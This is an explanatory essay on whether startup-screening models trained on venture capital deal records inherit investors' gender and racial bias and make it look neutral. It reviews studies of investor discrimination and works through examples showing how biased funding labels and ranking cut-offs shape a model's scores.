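# Can an algorithm trained on past investment deals inherit investors' bias and hide it?

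## How startup investors choose and what a model learns from their records

Venture capital funds invest other people's money in young companies in exchange for shares, and business angels do the same with their own money. Both turn away nearly everyone who asks, and a growing number of funds use a statistical model to sort the candidates before a person looks at them. The model learns from deal data, which are records of the startups investors saw, whether they funded or refused them, on what terms, and what became of them. If those investors judged founders partly by gender or ethnicity, the model may do the same, and a founder may find it harder to object to a model's score than to a person's decision. How serious these risks are depends on how investors choose, what the records leave out, and what engineers train the model to predict.

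### Finding and funding a startup

A fund collects money from limited partners, such as pension funds and wealthy families, and its general partners decide where to invest it. They profit if a company is later sold or lists on a stock exchange at a much higher price. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall, 2019) summarises a survey of almost 900 venture capitalists, in which the average firm screened 200 companies a year and invested in four. Over 30% of deals came through the investors' professional networks, another 20% through other investors and 8% through companies already in the portfolio. Investors found almost 30% themselves. Only 10% began with a founder writing to the firm, so much of the selection happens before anyone has judged the business.

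About one company in four gets a meeting, and a third of those reach the full partnership. Roughly half of that group goes on to due diligence, when the fund calls references and checks the market. About a third of the companies that reach due diligence receive a term sheet, the document that sets out the price and conditions of the investment.

An angel investor's process is shorter, with no committee and no limited partners to answer to. The angel hears about a company from acquaintances, a local angel group or a platform such as AngelList, which matches investors with startups, and then decides alone whether to invest, usually a smaller sum.

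### Why the founders count for so much

A company at this stage may consist of two people and an idea, so investors have little else to examine. In the survey, 95% of firms said the management team was an important factor, and 47% said it was the most important. Another 37% chose a business factor (product, market, business model or industry) as the most important. One in five respondents did not forecast cash flows when investing, and 9% used no quantitative measures.

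Investors may not act as they say they do in a survey, but an experiment on AngelList found a similar result. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws sent nearly 17,000 emails about startups to 4,500 active early-stage investors and randomly varied which facts each email showed. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team, but not to information about the startup's traction (its early progress with customers) or its existing investors. Investors with expertise in the startup's field responded to the team as strongly as the others did. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Bernstein's explanation is that experts can judge an idea themselves but still need someone able to carry it out.

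It is less clear whether investors are right to give founders this much weight. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied the internal records of a small Chicago fund that had scored 366 companies on team, market, product and prospects for exit. A high team score predicted that a company would raise at least $1 million. It did not predict whether the company would survive or raise $10 million or more, though the product score helped predict the larger rounds. The study covers one fund in one region, but the result fits two earlier machine-learning studies, of American and French deals, which concluded that investors give the team too much weight. Stereotypes can also influence how investors judge a team.

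Startup investors call their method pattern recognition or pattern matching. In its favourable sense, the term means ordinary expertise. Alumni Ventures' *Best Practices in Pattern Recognition* quotes Bruce Dunlevie of the fund Benchmark, who calls it an essential skill because successful companies tend to resemble earlier ones without repeating them. Holloway's online guide *Pattern Matching* uses the term for favouring founders who resemble past successes. It quotes Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup programme Y Combinator, as saying, "I can be tricked by anyone who looks like Mark Zuckerberg." Graham later said he was joking.

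Business Insider recounts that at an industry meeting in 2008, the well-known venture capitalist John Doerr described the founders of Amazon, Netscape, Yahoo and Google as "white, male, nerds who've dropped out of Harvard or Stanford". He said, apparently seriously, that this correlated with success more than anything else he had seen. (By 2015 he was calling venture capitalists "pathetic" on diversity, as Nusca reported in *John Doerr* (2015).) His claim was statistically flawed because he was looking only at winners. *What Do Great Founders Have in Common?*, an essay by the seed-stage fund Founder Collective, illustrates the problem with the fund's own portfolio. The author can almost see a type among its biggest successes, the technical founder with a good pedigree and an earlier company, but the same type is also common among its failures.

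### What deal databases keep and what they miss

Many research models are trained on commercial databases that anyone can subscribe to. *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball* (Jafari, Mobini Dehkordi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 studies that predict startup success and found that 28 relied mainly on venture databases, most often Crunchbase. PitchBook is a competing database with similar contents.

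The basic unit of these records is the financing round. *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning* (Bissoto, 2024) gives an example from Crunchbase. The payments company Stripe announced its Series C, a later-stage round, on July 31, 2015. It raised $100 million from eight investors, two of them corporations, at a valuation of $4.9 billion before the new money. Crunchbase lists Stripe under finance, fintech, mobile payments and software as a service. Few entries are this complete, and only about 4% of observations in Bissoto's sample included a valuation. Many recent companies have also not had time to succeed or fail, so Bissoto dropped the last five years of data from the main analysis.

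The missing record of refusals is a bigger gap. A startup that pitched to forty funds and got nothing may never enter the database, and one that got money on the fortieth attempt has an entry that omits the thirty-nine refusals. A researcher who treats every company without funding as rejected therefore mixes firms that investors turned down with firms that never asked for money.

Funds do keep some of this privately, which makes the Chicago records unusual. They cover 8,815 deals that the fund considered between August 2015 and December 2021, of which it invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan looked up the rest in PitchBook. Of the companies that the fund had passed over without a detailed look, 30% later raised at least $1 million in venture capital. Some of those refusals had nothing to do with quality, because the fund was looking for companies in the American Midwest, but even among Midwestern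 companies the figure was 24%. A refusal from one fund is therefore weak evidence that a company was bad. To calculate these figures, Jang and Kaplan had to assume that any company without a PitchBook entry had raised nothing.

PitchBook shows a company as it is now, but an investor who turned it down in 2016 could see only what was true then. If a model is given today's headcount as if it were the 2016 figure, it is using information the investor couldn't have had. Statisticians call this look-ahead bias, and Jafari and colleagues found that only a minority of studies explicitly guarded against it. Public databases also leave out the investor's impressions from the meeting and the reasons for the decision. A researcher who suspects bias would want to compare what the investor knew with what the investor decided, but these databases record at most the decision.

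### How a model scores one startup

Suppose two founders in Leeds run a company that sells scheduling software to dental clinics, employs four people and has raised £300,000. A model receives information about the company as a list of inputs, called features, which might include the number of founders, their degrees and previous employers, the sector, the city, the money raised so far and the number of website visits. In the studies that Jafari and colleagues reviewed, the most common features were funding history (68%) and attributes of the founders or team (60%).

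The model also needs a label, the recorded answer that it must learn to predict. The Leeds company has none yet, but thousands of older companies do. *Using Deep Learning to Find the Next Unicorn* (Cao, von Ehrenheim and colleagues, 2022) lists thirteen labels that researchers have used for "success". Several of the paper's authors work on Motherbrain, the in-house system of the investment firm EQT. Some of the labels record how the company fared, such as acquisition, a stock-market listing or survival for some number of years. Others record what investors did, such as putting in more money, and much of the later sections depends on that difference. Cao and colleagues explain that investors' decisions are tempting as labels because sales and listings are very rare and come so late that early data may be little help in predicting them.

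In supervised learning, a program fits a function *f* that takes a company's features *x* and returns a score *f(x)* close to the company's label *y*. The program scores each past company, measures how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats. Developers hold some companies back and test the finished model on them. Neither training nor testing checks whether a label was deserved. If the label is "investors funded it", and investors used to rate a certain kind of founder lower, the model reduces its error by doing the same.

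Suppose the model gives the Leeds company a score of 0.31. The score matters only relative to other companies' scores, because the fund ranks the thousand companies that came in this week and reviews only the top fifty. The Leeds company comes 212th, so no one opens its pitch deck.

Researchers usually report how well a model ranks as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

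AUC = P(score of a positive > score of a negative) + ½ P(the two are equal)

Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two companies that went on to get funding, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three that did not. Matching each funded company with each unfunded one gives six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three unfunded scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

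AUC covers the whole ranking, but a fund acts only on the top of it. When positives are rare, even a model with a high AUC can fill a shortlist with negatives. AUC also measures only agreement with the label, so when the labels are biased decisions, a model that copies them faithfully will score higher than a fairer model.

### What funds do with models now

Quantitative sourcing accounted for about 2% of deals in the survey that Gornall summarised, which ran from late 2015 to early 2016. There is no comparable industry-wide figure for today. The best recent evidence comes from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 30 practitioners between May and December 2025. All worked at funds that make substantial use of AI, mostly in Europe and North America, so the interviews describe early adopters. They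 included no angel investors.

At these funds, software monitors company registries, job postings, web traffic and commercial databases for promising startups. One fund's system takes in about a thousand leads a week and narrows them to a few dozen. Most of the data-driven funds then score companies with models and use explicit thresholds to decide which ones a person will review. Some models award points for founders' seniority, earlier exits or backing from highly regarded investors. Language models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, read pitch decks, call transcripts and contracts, and draft parts of the memo that partners will vote on.

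People still make the final decision at nearly all of these funds. Interviewees said that limited partners choose a fund for the people who run it, not for its models, and expect someone to answer for its investment decisions. Hellmann and colleagues found two exceptions. One fund counts its model as a third member of the investment committee, alongside two general partners, and discusses only deals that pass the model's screening. The other invests by algorithm alone, on terms fixed in advance, and never leads a round.

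Final human review helps founders less than it seems to if the model has already screened them out. One interviewee estimated that only the top 5 to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. For the rest, the model's score is in effect the decision, because the committee that could overrule it never sees the company.

People who work at the funds disagree about how this affects bias. Cao and colleagues present data partly as a remedy, arguing that human investors are inherently biased and that intuition cannot consistently produce good decisions. Several of the practitioners interviewed by Hellmann and colleagues fear that models trained on past deals will instead prefer founders who resemble those already backed, and so carry investors' old preferences into future portfolios. Both views are expectations from people close to the tools, and neither side offers a measurement of the effect.

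### The two claims

The first claim is that models inherit bias. Inherited bias is bias in a model's output that comes from biased decisions in its training records. The argument needs four premises:

1. Past investors treated some founders worse because of a protected trait, meaning a characteristic such as gender or ethnicity on which the law or morality forbids certain decisions to rest. A gap in funding between men and women does not establish this by itself.
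2. Those decisions shaped the deal data, either through the labels or by determining which companies have a record at all.
3. The features carry enough information about the trait for a model to reproduce the pattern, even if nobody enters gender or ethnicity.
4. Funds act on the resulting scores, so that new founders bear the cost.

The second claim is that models launder bias. Bias laundering means passing a biased judgment through a process that makes it look neutral, so that it escapes objection. This argument needs three premises:

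1. A biased judgment goes into the model, whether by inheritance or because someone chose the features or the label to get a certain result.
2. People take the model's score to be more neutral than the same judgment from a partner.
3. As a result the judgment meets less challenge, and the people who built, bought or used the model answer for less than they otherwise would.

A model can inherit bias without anyone hiding it, and the reverse is also possible. A fund could train a model that inherits bias from past deals, then measure that bias and publish the figures. A partner could also tune a model by hand to keep certain founders out and present its ranking as objective, even if the model had learned nothing from past deals.

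## Whether investors' past decisions were biased

The argument that an algorithm can inherit investors' bias assumes that past investors treated some founders worse because of their gender or ethnicity. The small share of venture capital that goes to women or to Black founders, which people usually cite as evidence, is consistent with several accounts of what investors did.

### Four meanings of bias

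Suppose 850 companies led by men and 150 led by women seek funding, and investors fund 2% of each group. Men close 17 deals and women close three, a split of 85% to 15%. This is bias in the sense of unequal shares of funding, but the investors could have made every decision without knowing any founder's gender. Equal funding rates don't prove fairness either. If the women's companies were stronger on average, 2% would be too low for them.

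The other meanings concern how an investor decides. An investor may simply dislike backing women, and turn down a woman's company that they expect to earn as much as a man's. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. An investor with nothing against women may still be unable to see how good a young company is, and fill the gap with what they know about the founder's group. This is statistical discrimination, and a simple version fits on one line:

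expected quality = w × (how good the company looks) + (1 − w) × (the group's average)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the evidence about the company is more reliable. Suppose a pitch looks like a 70 out of 100, w is 0.5, and companies in this field average 50 when men lead them and 46 when women do. The investor then expects 60 if a man gives the pitch and 58 if a woman does. An investor who requires at least 59 would fund only the man.

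Those averages were correct, but an investor with an exaggerated stereotype might believe that women's companies average 36, and so expect 53 from the woman. An investor who dislikes backing women might expect 60 from both founders but demand 65 from her.

Dislike, group averages and stereotypes all leave a woman seeking funding worse off because of her gender, so any of them would make investors' past decisions biased. They call for different remedies. Better information about each company reduces statistical discrimination, which relies on group averages, and experience ought to correct a stereotype, but neither does much about dislike. We can't distinguish the three from funding labels, because the label is "not funded" in every case.

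### How much money women and Black founders get

American companies with at least one female founder raised a record $73.6 billion in 2025, or 27.7% of the value of all US venture deals, according to a PitchBook release on Business Wire. More than $30 billion of that went to two AI companies, Anthropic and Scale AI, which each have a female co-founder. Removing both companies from the women's total and the national total lowers the share to about 18%. Lazarus (2026), in *Venture dollars to female founders doubled to a record $73 billion*, reports that the number of deals fell for the fourth year in a row, and that all-female teams lost more ground than mixed ones.

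The definition of a female-founded company changes the picture enormously. In 2024, by the count in PitchBook's *2024 US All In Female Founders in the VC Ecosystem*, companies with any female founder received 19.9% of the money and 25.1% of the deals. Teams made up only of women raised $3.7 billion in 816 deals, which works out at roughly 2% of the money. (PitchBook revises earlier years, so figures from different editions do not line up exactly.)

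Figures from Latin America and Britain also show large gender gaps in funding. Women's startups receive 4% of venture capital in Latin America, according to a study covered by Meio & Mensagem's *Startups de mulheres recebem 4% do capital de risco na América Latina* (2026). *Venture capital as male-lens investing* (2026) reports a gap in British data that is especially pronounced in AI software, the sector that attracts the most investment.

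*Funding Black High-Growth Startups* (Cook, Marx and Yimfor, 2022) has the best figures on Black founders. Software identified the race of more than 100,000 American founders from names and photographs, and people checked the results. In their first five years, companies with Black founders raised about a third as much venture capital as other companies started in the same year, industry and state. Black founders make up only 3.47% of those seeking venture capital, according to Columbia Business School's *Funding Black-Founded Startups* (2024).

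### Identical pitches under different names

Researchers can test whether gender itself matters by inventing a company and changing only the founder's name. For *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship* (2019), Gornall and Strebulaev wrote 50 pitches for fictitious startups and sent 79,677 emails to 28,433 venture capitalists and angels in the autumn of 2018. They sent each pitch under four names, such as Adam Jensen, Adam Liu, Jennifer Jensen and Jennifer Liu. They counted a reply as interested if the investor proposed a meeting or a call, referred the founder to someone else or, most often, asked for the pitch deck.

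Investors sent interested replies to a slightly higher share of emails with a woman's name (4.47%) than a man's (4.08%), and of emails with an Asian name (4.4%) than a White name (4.1%). Male investors also favoured women, so solidarity among women does not explain the result. This goes against what most people would have predicted, but the evidence is strong because the names were assigned to the emails at random.

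*Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship* also measures only replies to emailed pitches. A reply is the first step of many, and few of the deals that venture capitalists consider begin with an unsolicited pitch. Every invented founder was a graduate student at a highly ranked university. Gornall and Strebulaev point out that such a credential may reduce statistical discrimination, so founders without one might fare differently. They left out Black names, partly because they doubted that investors would recognise the names as Black. In the 2025 journal version, they recommend that future work study networks and in-person meetings.

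In *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry*, Zhang (2020) tried to get closer to a real investment decision by asking American venture capitalists to rate randomly generated startup profiles. They knew the profiles were invented, but a matching tool would use their ratings to recommend real startups, so they had a reason to answer honestly. On average, they did not penalise women or Asian founders. However, their ratings of women's companies fell as they tired during the session. By the end, they were 16.67% less likely to want to contact a company led by a woman than a similar one led by a man, and they would have given it 19.4% less money. The penalty for women and Asian founders appeared mainly among the most attractive startups.

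Zhang also asked investors how profitable they thought each company would be. Those who preferred not to contact women ranked women's companies 16.4 percentiles lower on expected returns than men's, while those who preferred to contact women ranked them 7.93 percentiles higher. Beliefs about profitability therefore seem to explain much of the split between investors. Zhang gave each investor a $15 gift card and let them donate part of it anonymously to a startup team. Male investors gave women $3.20 less than they gave men. Beliefs about profitability can't explain that gap, because the investors had no return at stake.

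Zhang recruited relatively few investors for the rating experiment, and they may not represent the industry. The investors had also read a consent form explaining the purpose of the research, which would tend to hide bias. The late-session effect rests on only part of the ratings, so it is less certain than the finding of no average penalty.

In a second experiment, Zhang emailed hypothetical pitches to more than 17,000 venture capitalists in spring 2020. Women's and Asian names raised the rate at which investors opened the emails by about 1%, in line with Gornall and Strebulaev's findings. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors spent 24% less time on pitches from Asian names than on those from White names, but the gap reversed in April.

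Equity crowdfunding, in which many people buy small stakes in a company through a website, also shows little sign of a penalty for female founders. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes a randomised trial by Bapna and Ganco in which male investors were as interested in women's ventures as in men's. Female investors slightly preferred women's ventures, and this preference came mostly from the less experienced women.

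### Decisions about real companies

Studies of real fundraising are less controlled than experiments, but they examine decisions that a model might learn from. For *Are Early Stage Investors Biased Against Women?* (2017), Ewens and Townsend obtained AngelList's internal data on 17,780 American startups that were trying to raise money, including those that failed. They could see when an investor passed a profile on to someone else or asked for an introduction, and they had the same online information as the investor.

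Male investors showed less interest in women's companies than in comparable companies led by men. After controls for the founder's education and experience, the team, the sector, the location and the amount sought, male investors were about eight percentage points less likely to share a woman's profile than a man's. Only 12.3% of startups were shared by anyone. The difference was 1.5 to 3.5 points for introductions, on a base of 17.6%, and 0.6 to 1.7 points for funding, on a base of 3.3%. The funding result is the weakest because Ewens and Townsend could identify the investor's gender in only 27% of successful rounds.

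Female investors, by contrast, favoured the women. If women's companies had some weakness that investors could see and researchers could not, female investors should have avoided them too. The women's companies they backed did about as well as the men's, which suggests that they were not accepting worse returns to help other women. A mild preference for their own gender among both male and female investors would still hurt women founders, because only about 8% of the platform's active investors were women.

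Hebert (2023), in *Gender Stereotypes and Entrepreneur Financing*, used French administrative records and a large survey of new firms, so the data include companies that never looked for an investor. Women were 48% less likely than men to get venture capital in sectors where men start most of the companies, but the gap closed in sectors where women start most of them. Hebert compared companies founded in the same year, county and narrow sector, and controlled for the founders' education, experience and wish to grow. Differences in these characteristics accounted for only a third of the overall gap in outside equity and venture capital.

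A general dislike of women should appear in every sector, so the French pattern looks more like a stereotype about which sectors suit women. Hebert found that female founders in male-dominated sectors were more educated, more experienced and more ambitious for growth than other female founders, and were much like the male founders in their sectors. An investor who judged them by the average woman in business would be making a mistake.

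Some investors admit to biased views about women founders when nobody can identify their individual answers. IMD's *The cost of venture capitalism's inherent gender (and other) biases* (2026) describes a survey of 361 venture capitalists by Koch, Berger and Kuckertz, who used the crosswise model. Respondents get a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born between January and March, and reveal only whether their two answers match. If a quarter of people would answer yes to the harmless question and 60% of respondents report a match, the share who hold the sensitive view is (0.60 + 0.25 − 1) / (2 × 0.25 − 1), or 30%. In the actual survey, an estimated 30.0% of men and 16.2% of women thought that women's participation in founding teams was overrated, as did 35.9% of seed-stage investors. The survey measures opinions, which some investors may not act on.

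Hebert's study and Ewens and Townsend (2020) also looked at how companies did after the investment. If investors set a higher bar for women, the women who clear it should do better than the men who get funded. Hebert found that in France, women's companies with venture capital were more likely than men's to survive three years and grew their revenue faster. Ewens and Townsend likewise found that among companies that attracted male investors, the women's did better than the men's.

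This outcome test is suggestive, but it has a well-known flaw. It compares averages, but the bar investors set for funding can be seen only in the cases that barely clear it. Suppose investors fund everyone with an expected return above 10. If the men they fund have expected returns of 11, 12 and 13, and the women 11 and 21, the women average 16 and the men 12, even though both faced the same bar. Successful exits are also rare. Only 4.6% of the AngelList companies that raised money had one by late 2016.

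Cook, Marx and Yimfor attribute about a third of the funding gap for Black founders to four measured differences, including smaller teams and fewer patents. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter nearly four times as much as the measured ones to explain the rest. The gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero after the Series B round, which they take as a sign that some investors start with wrong beliefs and later correct them. That is plausible, but the companies that get that far are a select group, and harsher selection early on could produce the same pattern. Cook and colleagues also found that Black partners were more likely to fund successful Black startups, which suggests that separate networks play a part.

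Investors' treatment of Black founders also changed with events. People of Color in Tech (2025) reports later research, co-authored by Marx, which found that investors were 36% more likely to fund Black-founded startups at the height of the Black Lives Matter movement. Most of the increase came from investors who had never backed a Black entrepreneur, and they were less likely to take a board seat or back another Black entrepreneur. A model trained on deals from that period would learn a somewhat different pattern from one trained on earlier deals.

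### What happens in the meeting

Kanze, Huang and colleagues studied a later stage than the email experiments did, using seven years of question-and-answer sessions at a startup competition in New York, with 189 entrepreneurs and 140 investors. According to Academy of Management's summary, *Investor biases widen the startup funding gender gap* (2018), 67% of the questions to men were about potential gains, such as how the company would win customers, and 66% of the questions to women were about avoiding losses, such as how it would keep them. Startups that mainly got questions about gains raised $16.8 million on average, compared with $2.3 million for those that mainly got questions about losses. According to Fortune (2017), male and female investors followed the same pattern.

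Only 23 of the founders were women, and the competition data can't show that the questions caused the difference in funding. Kanze and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 194 angel investors and 106 other people allocated twice as much to startups that had faced questions about gains. The experiment shows that the type of question can affect funding, but not why women got the less useful type, because it varied the questions and not the founder's gender.

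### Why the studies disagree

Sending an interested reply takes an investor a few seconds, but an investment may cost millions. An investor with doubts about female founders can ask for a pitch deck and act on those doubts later. Small disadvantages at each stage also compound. Suppose women are 9.5% more likely than men to get an interested reply but 10% less likely to pass each of four later stages. Their chance of investment is then 1.095 × 0.9⁴, or about 72% of a man's, even though an experiment that measured only replies would show investors favouring women.

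Zhang's own explanation is that investors take a cold email as a sign of a struggling startup, because strong ones usually reach them through an introduction. Investors are lenient toward women and Asian founders when little is at stake, but become harsher when a company is good enough to fund. This fits the rating experiment but is hard to reconcile with Gornall and Strebulaev's pitches, which professional investors had vetted and which came from students at prestigious universities. Zhang's explanation can account for those pitches only if investors discount a good pitch because it came in a cold email.

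A study's result also depends on which industries and investors it covers. Hebert's findings imply that a study of many industries will average a large gap in some with no gap in others. Zhang's sample included impact funds that set out to support founders from under-represented groups, and their decisions can offset those of investors who avoid such founders.

The results about funding are the most relevant to a model, because commercial databases record financing rounds and not replies to emails. Those results give reasonably good evidence of worse treatment for women in male-dominated sectors and for Black founders in early rounds. The evidence for Asian founders is thin, and some of it suggests they are treated better. None of these studies can show how much of the penalty comes from investors' dislike of certain founders and how much from their beliefs about them, although Zhang's profitability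 ratings and the French sector pattern both suggest that beliefs matter a great deal.

### What the pipeline explains

Many investors explain the gap by saying that few women ask them for money. It is true that few do, even on AngelList, where it is easier to start raising money than almost anywhere else. Only 15.8% of the founder-CEOs seeking capital there were women.

The same data give a rough estimate of how much this explains. Counting all investors, 13.7% of the men's companies and 11.4% of the women's got funding. If the two rates had been equal, women would have led 15.8% of the funded companies instead of about 13.5%. Most of the gap from an even split therefore existed before any investor on the platform made a decision. But this estimate counts companies rather than dollars, and women also set lower fundraising targets ($530,000 on average, against $690,000 for men).

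The pipeline does not explain why women who did apply succeeded less often, or why male and female investors reacted differently to the same companies. It also does not explain the gap for Black founders, because Cook and colleagues compared how much each company raised, and a small number of Black founders does not by itself make each of them raise less. The supply of founders may also depend on how investors behave. Ewens and Townsend note that some women may decide not to try to raise money because they expect it to be hard. In that case, part of the pipeline gap results from bias, or from investors' reputation for bias.

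A financing round in a database means that an investor made an offer and a founder accepted it, so a model trained on such rounds learns from the preferences of both. In *Discrimination in Two-sided Matching Market* (Feng, Gefen and colleagues, 2024), 141 American founders rated invented investor profiles and were 3.46 percentage points less interested in contacting women than similar men.

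## Models trained to predict who gets funded

Many startup models learn from funding labels, which record whether investors backed a company. Of the thirteen definitions of success that Cao and colleagues collected, six are based on a startup receiving money, for example by meeting a crowdfunding goal or raising a Series A. Funding is a reasonable measure partly because startups need outside money to develop a product and enter a market, which is why, according to *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success* (2024), researchers commonly treat funding events as success. Investors also benefit from knowing whether others will fund a company's next round, because a company that fails to raise it may close even if its product is good. But a model that accurately predicts those other investors' decisions will also reproduce any penalty they apply to women.

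### What counts as inherited bias

A model may score women's companies lower than men's without having inherited anything, because the companies may differ in ways that would matter to any investor. To isolate the inherited part, imagine training the same model twice, once on the decisions investors made and once on the decisions they would have made about the same companies if gender had played no part. Then:

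inherited bias = gender gap with the actual records − gender gap with the unbiased records

The gap can be a difference in average scores or in the share of good companies that pass, as long as the measure is the same both times.

Nobody has records of unbiased decisions, but researchers can sometimes estimate them. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) did this for an Asian platform that makes loans of about $450. Its staff favoured women, partly from preference and partly because they expected men to repay less reliably. Hu and colleagues simulated which loans the staff would have approved without either bias, then trained the same algorithm separately on the real and simulated approvals. They could check the results against a month in which the platform had approved every applicant.

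Among applicants who would repay, the algorithm trained on real approvals accepted women 7.49 percentage points more often than men. When it was trained on simulated approvals, the gap was 5.57 points, so only about 1.9 points were inherited. This algorithm learned from repayments, so the staff's bias could affect it only through which loans had a repayment record. A model trained to predict funding learns to predict the investors' decisions directly.

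### Why an accurate model reproduces the bias

Suppose 100 companies have exactly the same features and investors funded 30 of them. The model must give all 100 the same score *s*. Its squared error is 30(1 − *s*)² + 70*s*², which is smallest when *s* is 0.3, the share that investors funded. The same holds for every combination of features, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the score for a company with features *x* and a founder of gender *g* approaches:

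f(x, g) = P(funded | x, g)

This formula does not include merit. A score of 0.3 accurately measures how often investors fund such companies, but it measures quality only to the extent that investors fund on quality. Jang and Kaplan's evidence that investors overrate the team is a reason to doubt how far they do this. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, describe the general problem as someone trying to record a true label accurately but, because of a bias against certain groups, replacing it with a different one.

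Now suppose investors fund a company when their estimate of its quality, plus some random error, reaches a bar *c*, and that they set the bar higher for women by an amount τ. For a woman's company:

P(funded | x, woman) = P(estimate + error ≥ c + τ | x)

Raising τ can only lower this probability. A model that receives gender therefore scores women lower the more biased the investors were, whether the higher bar came from dislike or from a mistaken belief. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves this for police officers who search one racial group more readily than another. The direction is reversed for funding because bias makes a search more likely but an investment less likely. The proof allows for random errors by officers, but applies only to models that predict the officer's decision. The result is different for models that predict what a search found.

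Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give an idea of the size of the effect in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They took a standard dataset that records whether people earn more than $50,000 and relabelled some of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners. They then measured how much more often the model recognised high-earning men than high-earning women in unaltered test data. The gap was 0.08 with the original labels, 0.21 after they relabelled 20% of the high-earning women, and 0.52 after they relabelled 80%. The models did not receive gender as a feature, though they could infer it from other features.

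Removing 80% of the women from the training data, by contrast, left the gap at 0.09. Adding more women's companies to a fund's records will do little to reduce bias if the labels on those companies are biased. The damage from biased labels varied between datasets. In two where the other features only weakly predicted ethnicity, changing every positive label of the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference.

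### An example with 2,000 founders

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each lead a company, and 200 companies in each group are strong. Past investors treated them as follows.

| Companies | Number | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, led by men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Strong, led by women | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Ordinary, led by men | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Ordinary, led by women | 800 | 40 | 5% |

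Women led 90 of the 270 funded companies, or a third. A model given both strength and gender uses the share in the last column as each company's score. If a fund then backs the 200 highest-scoring companies, it picks the 200 strong companies led by men, and women's share falls from a third to zero.

If the model receives only strength, it gives every strong company 150/400, or 0.375, and every ordinary one 120/1,600, or 0.075. The 400 strong companies tie, and a fund that picks 200 of them at random ends up with about 100 led by women. (Leaving gender out works this well only because strength is the one remaining feature and has no connection with gender, which is rarely true of real features.)

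The fund may have no reason to notice anything wrong. Both models list only strong companies, whereas only 150 of the 270 companies that the old investors backed were strong. The model that excludes women also scores higher on the usual test, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.71 for the model without gender, because a founder's gender helps to predict what biased investors did.

High accuracy does not show that a model is less biased if the model was trained to predict human decisions. In *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI*, Katcharovski and Maxwell (2025) used language models to grade 600 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank* on factors such as barriers to entry, then trained a classifier to predict which pitches got a deal. It was right about 51 of 60 test pitches (85%), and they call it "less-biased". Gender is not among its inputs, which may reduce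 bias. But the accuracy figure measures only how often the model matched the investors' decisions, including any biased ones. Katcharovski and Maxwell also warn that a structured tool can sustain unfairness if its criteria contain bias.

### How a cut-off changes the size of a bias

The model that includes gender gives strong men scores twice as high as strong women, which matches the investors' past decisions. They funded one in two strong men and one in four strong women. Women disappeared from the list because the fund gave its 200 places to the companies with the highest scores, so every strong man got a place and no strong woman did. If the fund had instead held a lottery, with each company's chance in proportion to its score, women would have kept their third of the places.

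Women's share of the funding depends on how many companies the fund can back. With 300 places, it takes all the men's strong companies and 100 of the women's, so women again have a third. With 400, it takes every strong company and women have half. The same scores can therefore enlarge the investors' bias, match it or remove it. Venture capital funds so few of the companies it screens that it falls at the end of the range where the bias is enlarged. Matching the investors is not evidence of fairness. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) warns against that inference, because a measure of amplification compares a model only with its training data, which may already be biased.

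A small increase in investors' bias can make a yes-or-no model reject a whole category of companies it would otherwise have accepted. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider a disadvantaged group in which biased labellers mark some true positives as negatives. Suppose 80% of the women's companies in a category deserve funding, and investors wrongly refuse a fraction *v* of those. The share with a positive label is then 0.8 × (1 − *v*). A classifier that minimises its errors against these labels accepts the whole category while that share is above one half. At *v* = 0.37 the share is 0.504, so it accepts every company. At *v* = 0.38 the share is 0.496, so it rejects them all, including the nearly half with positive labels.

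Models trained on startup data seem prone to amplifying bias. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when the features barely separate positive cases from negative ones, even the best possible classifier can give the same answer nearly every time, although the labels are only slightly unbalanced. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found in controlled experiments with images that models amplified bias mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than the thing they had to predict. In startup data, a founder's first name usually reveals gender, while a company's prospects are hard for anyone to judge. However, results from images may not carry over to startups.

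Confidence cut-offs can have a similar effect. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested language models sold for sorting and yes-or-no decisions. The models' makers advise acting only on confident answers. On gender questions where the text did not settle the answer, following that advice removed many biased answers, but among the answers that remained, the stereotyped share rose from 76% to 85% for one model and from 81% to 100% for another.

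### Gender in a model of 48,676 startups

Cassion, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Investors Embrace Gender Diversity, Not Female CEOs*, trained models on real funding outcomes and looked at which features mattered most. Their Crunchbase data covered 48,676 companies, of which 80% had only male founders, 7% only female founders and the rest mixed teams. The models received thirteen features, all about the founders. Two were whether a man led the company and the gender make-up of the team. The others covered the number of founders, their universities, the companies they had started before and their earlier exits (sales or stock-market listings).

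The label was whether the company had reached an equity round. A company counted as positive if its latest funding was a Series A, a later round or a corporate round, and as negative if it was an angel, pre-seed or seed round or a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares).

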